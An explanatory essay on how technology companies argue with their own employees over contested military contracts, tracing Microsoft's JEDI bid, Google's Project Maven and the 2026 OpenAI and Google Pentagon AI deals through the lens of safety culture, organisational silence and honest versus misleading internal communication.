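# Internal persuasion campaigns at technology firms and their effect on safety culture

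## What internal persuasion and safety culture are

Technology companies sometimes have to defend a contract or product to their own employees. On 25 October 2018, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, used the company's monthly employee question-and-answer session to defend its recent bid for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon project to move military computing onto one supplier's cloud. A group of employees had urged the company not to take part, partly because they feared lethal uses, according to Defense One's *Microsoft bids on JEDI, declares commitment to DOD tech* (2018). *USA*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the dispute, reports that their open letter asked for clear ethical guidelines and some accountability over which uses the company would accept. Google had withdrawn from the same competition on 8 October.

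Smith put management's case in writing the next day, in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). He argued that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and that a company that leaves the market loses its say in how the military uses AI. He added that employees did not have to agree, and that anyone who wanted different work would get help moving. He also wrote that the company had "readily decided this summer" to pursue JEDI, so the session explained an existing decision rather than reopening it.

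The meeting and the post together make a small internal persuasion campaign, which is a planned effort by management to change what staff believe or say about a company decision or product. JEDI was a contested product, meaning a product, contract or research programme that a visible part of the staff thinks is wrong or dangerous. Much of this persuasion happens at all-hands meetings, which are open to everyone in a company or division and usually include questions to leaders after they speak. Companies also use memos, internal software, rules for staff forums and, occasionally, covert campaigns. The stakes are highest at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees are often the first people able to see that a system is dangerous, and for a while may be the only ones.

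### Informing, persuading, misleading and coercing

A company informs its staff when it gives them true and relevant facts and lets them draw their own conclusions. It persuades when it argues openly for a conclusion. It misleads when it plants a false belief by making false statements, leaving out relevant facts such as evidence against its claims, or hiding who is speaking. It coerces when staff face a penalty for disagreeing or refusing.

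In an invented memo, a vice-president writes to the engineers at a company that sells image-recognition software to a border agency: "The software picks out lorries for an officer to search. It detains nobody. In the trial, officers using it missed a third less contraband. If we leave, a less careful supplier will take our place. I hope you will be proud to stay."

The memo's opening sentences are information, provided the trial figure is right, and the last is persuasion. Its forecast about a rival can't be checked like a trial result, but the vice-president signs it as an opinion and the engineers can argue back. If the same trial had also shown that the software wrongly picked out drivers of one nationality twice as often as others, and the vice-president had read this but left it out, the memo would be misleading even though every sentence in it was true. The company also misleads staff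 if it hires a public-relations firm to post supportive replies in the staff forum under employees' names, even if each reply is accurate. If an engineer loses a bonus for asking for other work, that is coercion, however honest the memo was.

The question about withheld evidence is the hardest to apply, because every advocate chooses which facts to present. A workable test is whether management withheld a fact that would have changed a reasonable reader's mind. A false claim that the manager sincerely believed is a mistake rather than deceit, though it still misinforms staff. Coercion may not be visible in the text, so testing for it requires checking what later happened to the people who refused. Microsoft's offer of transfers passes as written, but whether it passed in practice depended on how the people who accepted it fared afterwards, which nobody could know when Smith wrote.

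### Why companies argue with their own staff

Managers argue for the work instead of simply assigning it because the people who can build advanced AI systems are scarce, and most of them could find another job quickly. They can refuse a project, pass its documents to a journalist, or leave. In 2018, enough Google staff refused to work on Project Maven, a drone-imagery contract, that they helped to end the deal. In June 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned over the company's new AI contracts with the Pentagon, calling the resignation "unavoidable". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relayed an October report by the BBC, which had spoken to several technology workers, including some who had recently resigned from Google DeepMind. These are few people for a company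 of Google's size, but a director is expensive to replace, and a public resignation may lead colleagues to reconsider their own position.

Management has good reasons beyond retention to make its case to employees. Managers often know things that staff do not, such as the terms of a contract, and employees who hear nothing from them will rely on rumour. Somebody also has to decide what an army may buy. Smith pointed out that elected and civilian authorities, Congress and the courts control the American military, and on that view a few hundred engineers have no better mandate than a government to make that decision.

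Persuasion also has a safety argument in its favour, which the psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents, took from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) explains that people who share the same working assumptions can act alone in an emergency and still act consistently, without anyone watching them. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres depend on this. The same chapter gives Weick's counter-argument that teams of unlike people notice more, because similar people tend to see similar things. So it matters what management wants its staff to agree about. Agreement on how to run a test or escalate a fault probably makes an organisation safer, while agreement that the product is harmless leaves fewer people who might notice if it is not.

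The dissenters at Microsoft had another reply to the claim that staying in the market gives a company influence. The claim is a promise about the future, and staff can hold a company to it only if the company says which uses it would refuse and who checks. The dissenters had asked for roughly this in their letter.

### Safety culture and its components

Safety culture means the shared beliefs and habits that determine whether people notice, report and act on hazards. In 1995 the risk of a passenger being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. Reason attributed most of that gap to safety culture, but this was a judgement, since he did not separate culture from money or national regulation. His account of the components of a safety culture has lasted. NASA's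 *SMA Program Profile* (2014) describes a close variant, with an "engaged culture" among its five factors.

Reason's model centres on an informed culture, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of what could make it fail. He considered this nearly the same as a safety culture, and the model's other components support it.

In a reporting culture, people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. American aviation built one by making reports safe to file. Under the rules of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who inadvertently broke a regulation and reported it within ten days could avoid a fine or suspension, as long as there was no crime or accident and the pilot had a clean record. The system received over 30,000 reports in 1995.

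Reporting depends in turn on a just culture, where people trust that honest reports will not hurt them and know which conduct will be punished. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty. He used an example from the safety consultant David Marx, in which two technicians make the same error of missing a crack in an aircraft's fuselage. The first used a work stand and bright lights, as the airline required. The second took a reckless risk by just walking underneath with a torch.

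In a flexible culture, authority passes to whoever knows most when pressure rises. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) describes aircraft carriers on which senior non-commissioned officers guided lieutenants during intense flying, and the usual ranks applied again afterwards. In a learning culture, people are willing to act on what the reports show. Reason recounts that the London managers of Barings Bank failed to do this. Shortly before the bank collapsed, they noticed tens of millions of pounds missing from their Singapore office's accounts, but they always treated other matters as more urgent.

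Reason wrote that adults' attitudes are hard to change by direct persuasion, but that practices are easier to change, and people who act in a new way may come to believe in it. If he was right, a rule about what employees may post in a forum could shape their beliefs more than an executive's talk does.

Writers on AI risk have applied the idea to AI developers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) traces a company's risk culture to the "tone at the top", meaning what senior leaders communicate about risk and safety, and warns that a poor culture can lead those leaders to underestimate risk. Written commitments are easier to assess than tone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for its speak-up culture, based on promises of anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but 50% for risk culture more broadly. Both scores are based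 on what the company wrote down, so they are subject to Reason's caution that an organisation can have all the right components and still not have a safety culture.

### Speaking up and keeping quiet

Researchers use "voice" to mean raising a problem or objection at work. It includes both questions at all-hands meetings and formal safety reports. Whistleblowing is narrower and means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

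Organisational silence is a widespread habit among employees of keeping known problems to themselves. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) introduced the term for a collective climate in which most people conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument by the same researchers, reports that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern. The students were a convenience sample, and one such occasion in a career does not show that a company has a climate of silence. Fear is only part of the explanation. When Milliken and two colleagues studied 40 employees of knowledge companies, the belief that speaking up would change nothing was the third most common reason for silence, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*.

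Psychological safety is the shared belief that one can speak up in a team without punishment or humiliation. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, measured it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams with more of it did more of the things that produce learning. It does not require leaders to agree with what they hear, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* lists the belief that it does as a misconception. Because psychological safety is shared within a team, an engineer may talk freely to five close colleagues and still say nothing in front of the chief executive.

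A chilling effect occurs when people who have not been punished themselves stay silent because they saw others punished or cannot tell what is punishable. One dismissal can have this effect across a whole company, particularly if management does not explain what conduct led to it.

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold because of social or career pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987. He later added that people who pretend to support something must usually also hide the knowledge that makes them doubt it. This matters for safety because an engineer who feigns enthusiasm for a product cannot easily circulate the test results that show its faults.

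Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately doubt something but each thinks the others accept it. Preference falsification can cause it, since people see only what their colleagues say in public. Managers can make the same mistake because, as Morrison and Milliken note, they may interpret silence as consensus.

### From message to correction

A campaign can affect safety through a sequence of steps. Management sends a message, and some employees change their beliefs about the product. Their new beliefs make them more or less willing to report problems, which changes how many reports reach people with the power to act. The organisation then corrects the fault or leaves it alone. Any of these steps may fail. Staff may not believe the message. They may believe it and go on reporting, since a person can think military work is legitimate and still object loudly to a faulty targeting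 model. A report may also reach the right people and lead to nothing, as the Barings case shows.

The message can reduce reports without changing any beliefs, if employees take it as a signal of what is safe to say. To executives, this looks the same as persuasion, because objections become rarer in both cases. An anonymous channel might recover what frightened employees know about a hazard, but employees who have come to believe that there is no hazard would have nothing to report. The reporting threshold is the estimated chance of harm above which an employee finds it worthwhile to report a risk. Persuasion lowers the estimate, while fear raises the threshold. A truthful campaign about real dangers would instead bring in more reports.

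Reason's account of Chernobyl comes close to showing the whole sequence. The Soviet authorities wanted citizens to believe that nuclear power was perfectly safe, and to protect that belief they released no information about accidents, even to people in the industry who needed it. One engineer wrote that for 35 years the plants had not told each other about their mishaps. In April 1986 the Chernobyl operators disabled one safety system after another to finish a test, and one of the plant's managers described a nuclear power station as only a big samovar. Other Soviet plants had worked under the same secrecy but declined the same test as too risky, so official reassurance cannot have been the only cause. The Soviet state also controlled all information about accidents, a power that no technology company has.

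### What leaks, lawsuits and former employees can show

Most of what outsiders know about internal persuasion comes from leaked documents, court cases and former employees, and each source distorts the picture. Employees leak memos that anger them, so fair and dull briefings rarely surface and the public record makes management look more manipulative than it usually is. The opposite error is just as likely, because nobody has a motive to leak a campaign that convinces everybody, so the most effective campaigns may be missing from the record. Lawsuits can bring out sworn testimony and whole email chains, but only where somebody had a legal claim and did not settle early, and lawyers on both sides choose what to put before the court. Former employees speak from direct experience, but some have a grievance, and others have signed agreements that discourage criticism, which biases the evidence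 the other way.

Honest witnesses can also be wrong about motives. Morrison and Milliken describe how, when a colleague voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion, coworkers conclude that the dissent was the cause. They may be right, but most people who repeat the conclusion heard it second-hand. Company statements have a different weakness, which is that they give management's side. Smith's post about the October session, for example, leaves out what employees asked. A leaked memo is good evidence of what management wrote but much weaker evidence of what its readers came to believe.

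## How Google argued for Project Maven to its staff, 2017 to 2018

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. The programme used machine learning to find and label vehicles, buildings and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories, so that analysts could go straight to them. It also allowed the military to track individuals as they came and went from different places, according to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google joined as a subcontractor in September 2017. After staff found out in February 2018, managers made several specific claims to them about the work. Journalists later obtained emails that managers had sent one another at the time, which allow outsiders to check some of those claims.

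### A contract kept quiet

In September 2017 the people who knew about the deal discussed by email how to present it to the press. They included Google's defence sales team, its communications staff and Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) published parts of the exchange. Li called the contract "red meat to the media" and wanted to protect the "very positive images" Google Cloud had built around humane uses of AI. Aileen Black, who led sales to the US government, expected Google's role to "eventually get out" and asked whether it would be best to release the news "on our terms".

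Google did not announce the contract. It ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, which obscured Google's role from the public, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). Black reported that the Pentagon would not mention Google without the company's approval. In another email that month, she worried about freedom-of-information requests and wrote of the need "to keep Google under the radar" (The Intercept, 2019).

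The published extracts are about journalists, not employees. Most staff did not know that the contract existed, so management had no need to argue for it. As work continued in October, the general in charge of Maven met 50 members of the team at Google, and a group from Google Cloud visited an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would start testing its software in June 2018. Some people objected at this stage, but the contract continued. Drawing on interviews with 32 current and former employees, Kowitt (2019) found in *Inside Google's Civil War* that several senior engineers had escalated their concerns internally before most of their colleagues heard about Maven.

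### Town halls, a petition and resignations

In late February 2018, an employee wrote an unsanctioned post about the contract on Google's internal social network, and word spread inside the company. Gizmodo and The Intercept reported the contract on 6 March. Within a week, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), which opposes autonomous weapons, wrote to Google's leaders asking them to respond to its concerns.

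Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, defended Maven at a company meeting soon after the news broke. That month, at TGIF, Google's weekly all-hands meeting, an employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology. She asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered that being able to ask the question there was a powerful voice in itself. His reply addressed her freedom to speak rather than her question about influence. People who often get such replies may conclude that speaking up is safe but useless.

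Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". About 3,100 people had signed by early April, when the letter reached the *New York Times*. The count was close to 4,000 by mid-May and above 4,600 in June, according to Firstpost, and Kowitt gives a final figure of nearly 5,000.

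Management moved to longer meetings, holding three town halls on the ethics of AI. Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) describes one in April at which Greene called Maven a "proof of concept" but did not explain what it was meant to prove. She repeated that Google would not build weapons but did not define "weapons". Several employees who spoke to the outlet afterwards were surprised to learn that Google might also bid for JEDI.

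An attendee told Gizmodo (2018) that Greene and other employees had hosted several discussions with speakers for and against Maven, and that these emphasized how hard it was to write an ethics policy for machine learning. Gizmodo did not name the speakers. A debate like this is a fairer way to persuade staff than a memo, because they hear the objections from people who believe them.

By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Many wrote down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Some objected to any military work, while others thought that people rather than algorithms should do work that could lead to killing. They also complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections. Among those who stayed, organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven at TGIF every week, and a few people refused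 to interview job candidates.

On Friday 1 June, Greene told the Cloud division's weekly meeting that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as a source put it in Alba's *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*. People who described the announcement to The Intercept said she did not promise to avoid other military AI contracts.

Google published its AI principles on 7 June. They ruled out four kinds of application:

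- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles might not have forbidden Maven, since a company could argue that the principal purpose of labelling video is to save analysts' time. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles. Google removed the weapons and surveillance limits in February 2025, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2025).

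### "Only" $9 million

Greene told a town hall that the contract was "only" for $9 million, according to a *New York Times* report that The Intercept cited. The leaked emails contain much larger sums, but the figures measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Greene, speaking to staff in 2018 | The contract, on a basis she is not reported to have explained |
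| $15 million | Black's email, September 2017 | Google's share over 18 months |
| $25–30 million | The same email | The total deal, including other companies' shares |
| $250 million a year | The same email | Budgeted spending as the programme grew |
| $100 million | The Pentagon, about a month after the disclosure | Extra money for the whole of Maven |

Greene's figure of $9 million should be compared with her sales team's September estimate of $15 million over 18 months. Spread evenly, that estimate comes to $10 million a year, so Greene may have been giving roughly one year's revenue, or the estimate may have fallen since September. If she meant the value of the whole contract, her figure was false by her sales team's estimate. Google's spokesperson declined to comment on the emails.

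Black wrote in the email, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue, but the phrase reads more naturally as the Pentagon's budget for the programme, to be divided among its suppliers. On that reading, the email doesn't show that Greene understated the contract nearly thirtyfold.

The word "only" is harder to defend than the $9 million figure. Black had told colleagues that Maven was "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud, apparently meaning JEDI. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) explained that the contract was part of Greene's own push to sell cloud services to the government. Greene must therefore have known that the contract was valuable to Google largely because of the work it might lead to. An employee deciding whether to object would have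 wanted to know whether this was a small pilot or the start of a military business. Leaving out the possible later work was misleading, even if the $9 million figure was accurate on some basis.

### "Non-offensive" use

Google said that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Greene assured employees that it would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". These statements are a defensible description of what the software did, and the Air Force's vice chief of staff gave a similar account. The staff letter, which IT-Online (2018) reprinted, accepted that Greene's assurance "eliminates a narrow set of direct applications".

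The description was incomplete because it covered the labelling but not what the labelling was for. The Pentagon had already announced that intelligence analysts were using Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State. Google's software was probably not involved in those strikes, since the company's internal timeline put the start of user testing in June 2018. But the strikes show what the wider programme was for, and an analyst who finds a vehicle sooner can help someone else strike it sooner.

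A Google spokesperson also said that the company's part was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes". The contract might confirm this, but outsiders cannot check because the Pentagon withheld all 5,000 pages of records it found in response to The Intercept's request. Greene wrote in a post for Google on 7 June that the company "can not control all downstream uses of our technology". That is true of most suppliers, so she could describe the work's purpose to her staff but could not guarantee how the military would use it.

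### Open-source software that anyone could use

In March Google said it was providing the Pentagon with open-source programming tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. In April, in a statement quoted by Firstpost, it described Maven as using "open-source object-recognition software available to any Google Cloud customer". This was true of the TensorFlow component, which was free to everyone.

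It was false to describe Google's whole contribution as TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software. Emails reviewed by Gizmodo show Google and its partners working extensively on machine-learning algorithms for the Pentagon, with the goal of a system that could watch entire cities, according to TOLOnews's version of the report. Quartz reports that Google pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool in which a user could click on a building and "see everything associated with it". The pitch does not show that Google delivered this tool, but the internal timeline also records engineers continually improving the software with the military, including its user interface. The Pentagon was paying for that expertise and labour, since it could have downloaded TensorFlow for free.

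There was a better argument behind the claim. If the basic tools are free, the military can still use them after Google leaves. Gizmodo acknowledged that this complicated the employees' demand. Later events partly support this argument. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) reported an email in which Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

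The April statement also called Maven "a well-publicized DoD project". The Pentagon had publicised the programme, but Google had taken care to avoid publicity about its own involvement.

### Principles before further work

At the April town hall, Greene said that Google would have its ethical principles in place before committing to any further work on Maven or anything similar. She reportedly said she regretted that the principles had not existed before the company signed the contract. Google kept the promise as worded by publishing the principles in June and taking no follow-on contract.

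Staff had reason to doubt Google's assurances at the time. Google had said in early March that it was drafting policies, and employees told Gizmodo that the company had promised them an update within a few weeks. By mid-May they had seen no document, and work under the existing contract had continued. Greene also wrote in her June post that Google "saw the need for a set of principles" when it first considered the contract. If so, managers recognised the gap in 2017 and signed anyway, which is worse than the oversight Greene's regret in April might have suggested.

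### Why the arguments failed

Some employees already knew enough to doubt what Google told them. In April, while the company was describing the software as available to any customer, employees called Maven a "customised AI surveillance engine" in their letter to Pichai. The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement, so they cannot explain the petition or the first resignations. But they gave everyone else written evidence that the sceptics had been right about the size and purpose of the deal.

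Employees could also discuss their views with each other. Google had tens of thousands of internal message boards and mailing lists, some of which it later closed, and staff used the company's own tools to circulate the letter, the resignation stories and mocking memes. A signed letter counters pluralistic ignorance because anyone with private doubts can see that thousands of colleagues share them. The organising continued after the dispute over Maven. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, took part in the resistance to Maven and then helped to organise the November 2018 walkout.

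Leaving was also easy for people with such scarce skills. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who says her work would have enabled later stages of Maven, called the project a betrayal and quit. The resignations threatened recruitment, since one departing employee told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join.

Kowitt reports that the argument about supporting "our" military did not always persuade Google's global workforce. Google had recruited many of these employees with the motto "Don't be evil" and had encouraged them to question decisions. Management's concealment of the contract gave them a further grievance, which arguments about drones could not address.

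Management may still have persuaded some employees who did not sign the petition. Google and its parent company had more than 100,000 employees by 2019, so roughly one in twenty signed. The rest may have accepted management's case, had no opinion, or disagreed and kept quiet, and a petition does not show which. The campaign clearly failed to quieten the people who objected.

### Staff pressure or bad publicity

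Greene herself said on 1 June that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She could have meant the reaction of employees, the press or both. There was plenty of outside criticism, including a letter from more than 700 academics. The timing also fits a concern about publicity, since Greene spoke the day after The Intercept published the emails.

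But Google had already held out against almost three months of bad press. Earlier that week, it had also told the *New York Times* that its forthcoming principles would exclude the use of AI in weaponry, so it had taken that part of its new position before the emails were published. Meanwhile, the petition had grown and people had begun to resign. In *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote that the company was hoping to head off a rebellion by its employees.

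The two explanations also overlap, because staff produced much of the publicity. Employees told Gizmodo about the contract, someone leaked the letter, and the resignations also made news. Without the internal revolt, Maven would probably have been a smaller story about one more Pentagon supplier. The comparison with 2026 supports this, though much else had changed by then. Fortune (2026) reported that Google signed a deal for classified military use of its AI despite press coverage and an open letter from nearly 600 employees.

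Business considerations may have made the retreat easier. A senior defence official told Defense One that the internal dispute was "baggage" that made Google a less attractive partner, and Data Center Knowledge's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* judged that the company was a long shot for the big cloud contracts even before the protests. Google also completed the work it had promised and let the agreement expire, so it did not have to break it.

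Pichai later played down the role of the protest. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference that year, explaining that he had listened to the people who actually worked on building AI. If his account is right, the number of signatures mattered less than the opinions of a few specialist employees whom Google would have struggled to replace.

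## Memos, all-hands meetings and silence over military AI in 2026

Anthropic was the first AI developer whose models the Pentagon used on its classified networks. In February 2026 defence officials demanded that the company allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and strike targets without direct human oversight. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally applied to foreign adversaries. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI reached its own agreement that night, and Google followed in April. Some employees at both companies wanted the same limits as Anthropic.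 OpenAI's leaders argued with them in memos and meetings, while Google's leaders hardly mentioned the contract.

### Six days at OpenAI

On Thursday 26 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. He also wrote that he wanted a classified contract and would ask for it to cover "any use except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of the exceptions. Anthropic wanted its limits to hold whatever the law allowed, whereas Altman's wording tied them to existing law and to where the software ran. Employees had to read the memo closely to notice this difference.

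The same day, employees of OpenAI and Google signed a joint open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The Decoder gave an early count of nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total later reached nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), or almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They were trying to break pluralistic ignorance, which can exist between companies as well as inside one.

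OpenAI held an all-hands meeting on Friday afternoon, just after Trump's order. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes the meeting based on an attendee's account and a written summary. Altman told staff that an agreement was emerging. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", meaning the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use. He also said the government would not force the model to do a task it refused, and was willing to name OpenAI's red lines in the contract. He announced the deal publicly a few hours later, so staff heard about it before the public did, but too late to influence it.

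Two of OpenAI's national security officials also spoke. One said Anthropic's talks had broken down because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through blog posts. The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quoted a third account from a US official, Jeremy Lewin, who said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected. If Lewin was right, the companies differed over terms, but OpenAI's staff had been told that the problem was Amodei's behavior.

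The deal angered some employees and many customers, who sent Anthropic's Claude app to the top of Apple's download chart. On 2 March OpenAI announced changes to the contract. Altman admitted in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

At a second all-hands on Tuesday, Altman took questions from staff for the first time since the agreement. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, he said that employees might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Both accounts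 rely on unnamed sources. In context, "you" appears to mean OpenAI as a supplier, and Altman was describing what the Pentagon would accept. He was not forbidding staff to criticise the contract, although people who saw the sentence out of context could easily have thought he was.

### Altman's arguments

The remark about Iran and Venezuela echoes Brad Smith's argument at Microsoft in 2018 that elected authorities control the military. This is a strong argument against letting a company approve each operation, since its employees would never agree on which strikes were justified. It is a weaker argument for signing a contract, because the government can still buy elsewhere if a company declines to sell. OpenAI did not fully follow the argument, since it asked for restrictions and said it kept full control of its safety stack.

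OpenAI's public statement also implied that a laxer rival would otherwise take the work. It contrasted OpenAI's layered safeguards with those of other developers that had "reduced or removed" theirs. xAI was such a rival, having already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. But Axios reported that xAI's model was not seen as a full substitute for Claude, so a refusal by OpenAI would have disadvantaged the Pentagon, and its acceptance made Anthropic easier to replace. The argument also gets stronger each time a company acts on it, because the next company can cite that company as the rival. OpenAI had asked the government to offer its terms to all developers, which could have set a minimum standard, but in April Google signed terms that legal experts judged weaker.

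The claim that safeguards would remain is easier to check, because OpenAI published part of the contract. The original text let the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes. It barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban did not apply where those rules require no human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time, even if the government later changes them. But the published extract specifies a dated version of only one policy, a directive on autonomous weapons, and does so in a sentence about testing. The unpublished clauses may contain further protections.

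On 28 February, OpenAI wrote of surveillance that it was "confident that this cannot happen". Two days later it added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers, and said that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The first assurance was therefore stronger than the original wording supported. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new wording a significant improvement with regard to surveillance but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons.

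A freedom-of-information lawsuit later raised more direct doubt about Altman's promise to staff that the government would not override a refusal. The Pentagon released a version of the contract that asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Altman's promise would mean little for a model built to rarely refuse. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number. OpenAI says that the released text was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The documents prove that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, but not that OpenAI agreed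 to the clause.

Altman called the deal sloppy, conceding problems with its timing and appearance but defending the decision itself. The deal was rushed, so the apology may well have been sincere. But the complaints went beyond the rollout. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it", and the company changed the contract as well as its explanation. Some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned staff, which would have tested the assurances far better than another meeting.

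OpenAI kept the amended contract, and at least one senior employee resigned. The company has since moved further into defence. In November it hired former Army secretary Dan Driscoll, two months after he left the Pentagon, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### Google's missing weapons pledge

Google had already withdrawn the promise it made after Maven. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. The change was especially awkward for DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 on a promise not to use its technology for military purposes. In 2018 Hassabis and the lab had also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

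Hassabis defended the change in an interview. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the lab, quotes and disputes the interview in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He took it as a message to employees as well as to the public. Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous, nobody could assume democratic values would win, and companies therefore needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

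The argument about danger may be right, but it's a reason for changing the principles and doesn't show that they hadn't changed. The 2018 list ruled out certain uses however large the benefit, and Google replaced it with case-by-case judgement. Hassabis made a better argument in a book about DeepMind, where he said that people who draw bright lines years in advance will probably put them in the wrong places.

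There is some evidence that case-by-case review can work. In February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google officially cited a lack of resources. Turner credited Google for this, but objected that reviewers can only weigh uses they know about, and that a company selling a general-purpose model for classified work will not know about most of them.

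### A letter, a contract and a memo

In late February 2026 Turner organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to do everything he could to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines. About 250 employees signed it within a day or two, by Turner's count. He writes that during March senior managers kept telling him not to worry, because Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner paraphrases these private conversations and concedes that readers cannot verify them. The managers may have believed what they said. If his account is accurate, their reassurance could have discouraged opposition more effectively than any defence of military AI, since employees who expect no deal have no reason to organise against one.

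On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They thought Google could not enforce limits on uses it could not see, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), so its leaders are unlikely to have considered the letter first.

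Under the contract, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. The parties state that the system is not intended for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. But Google cannot veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

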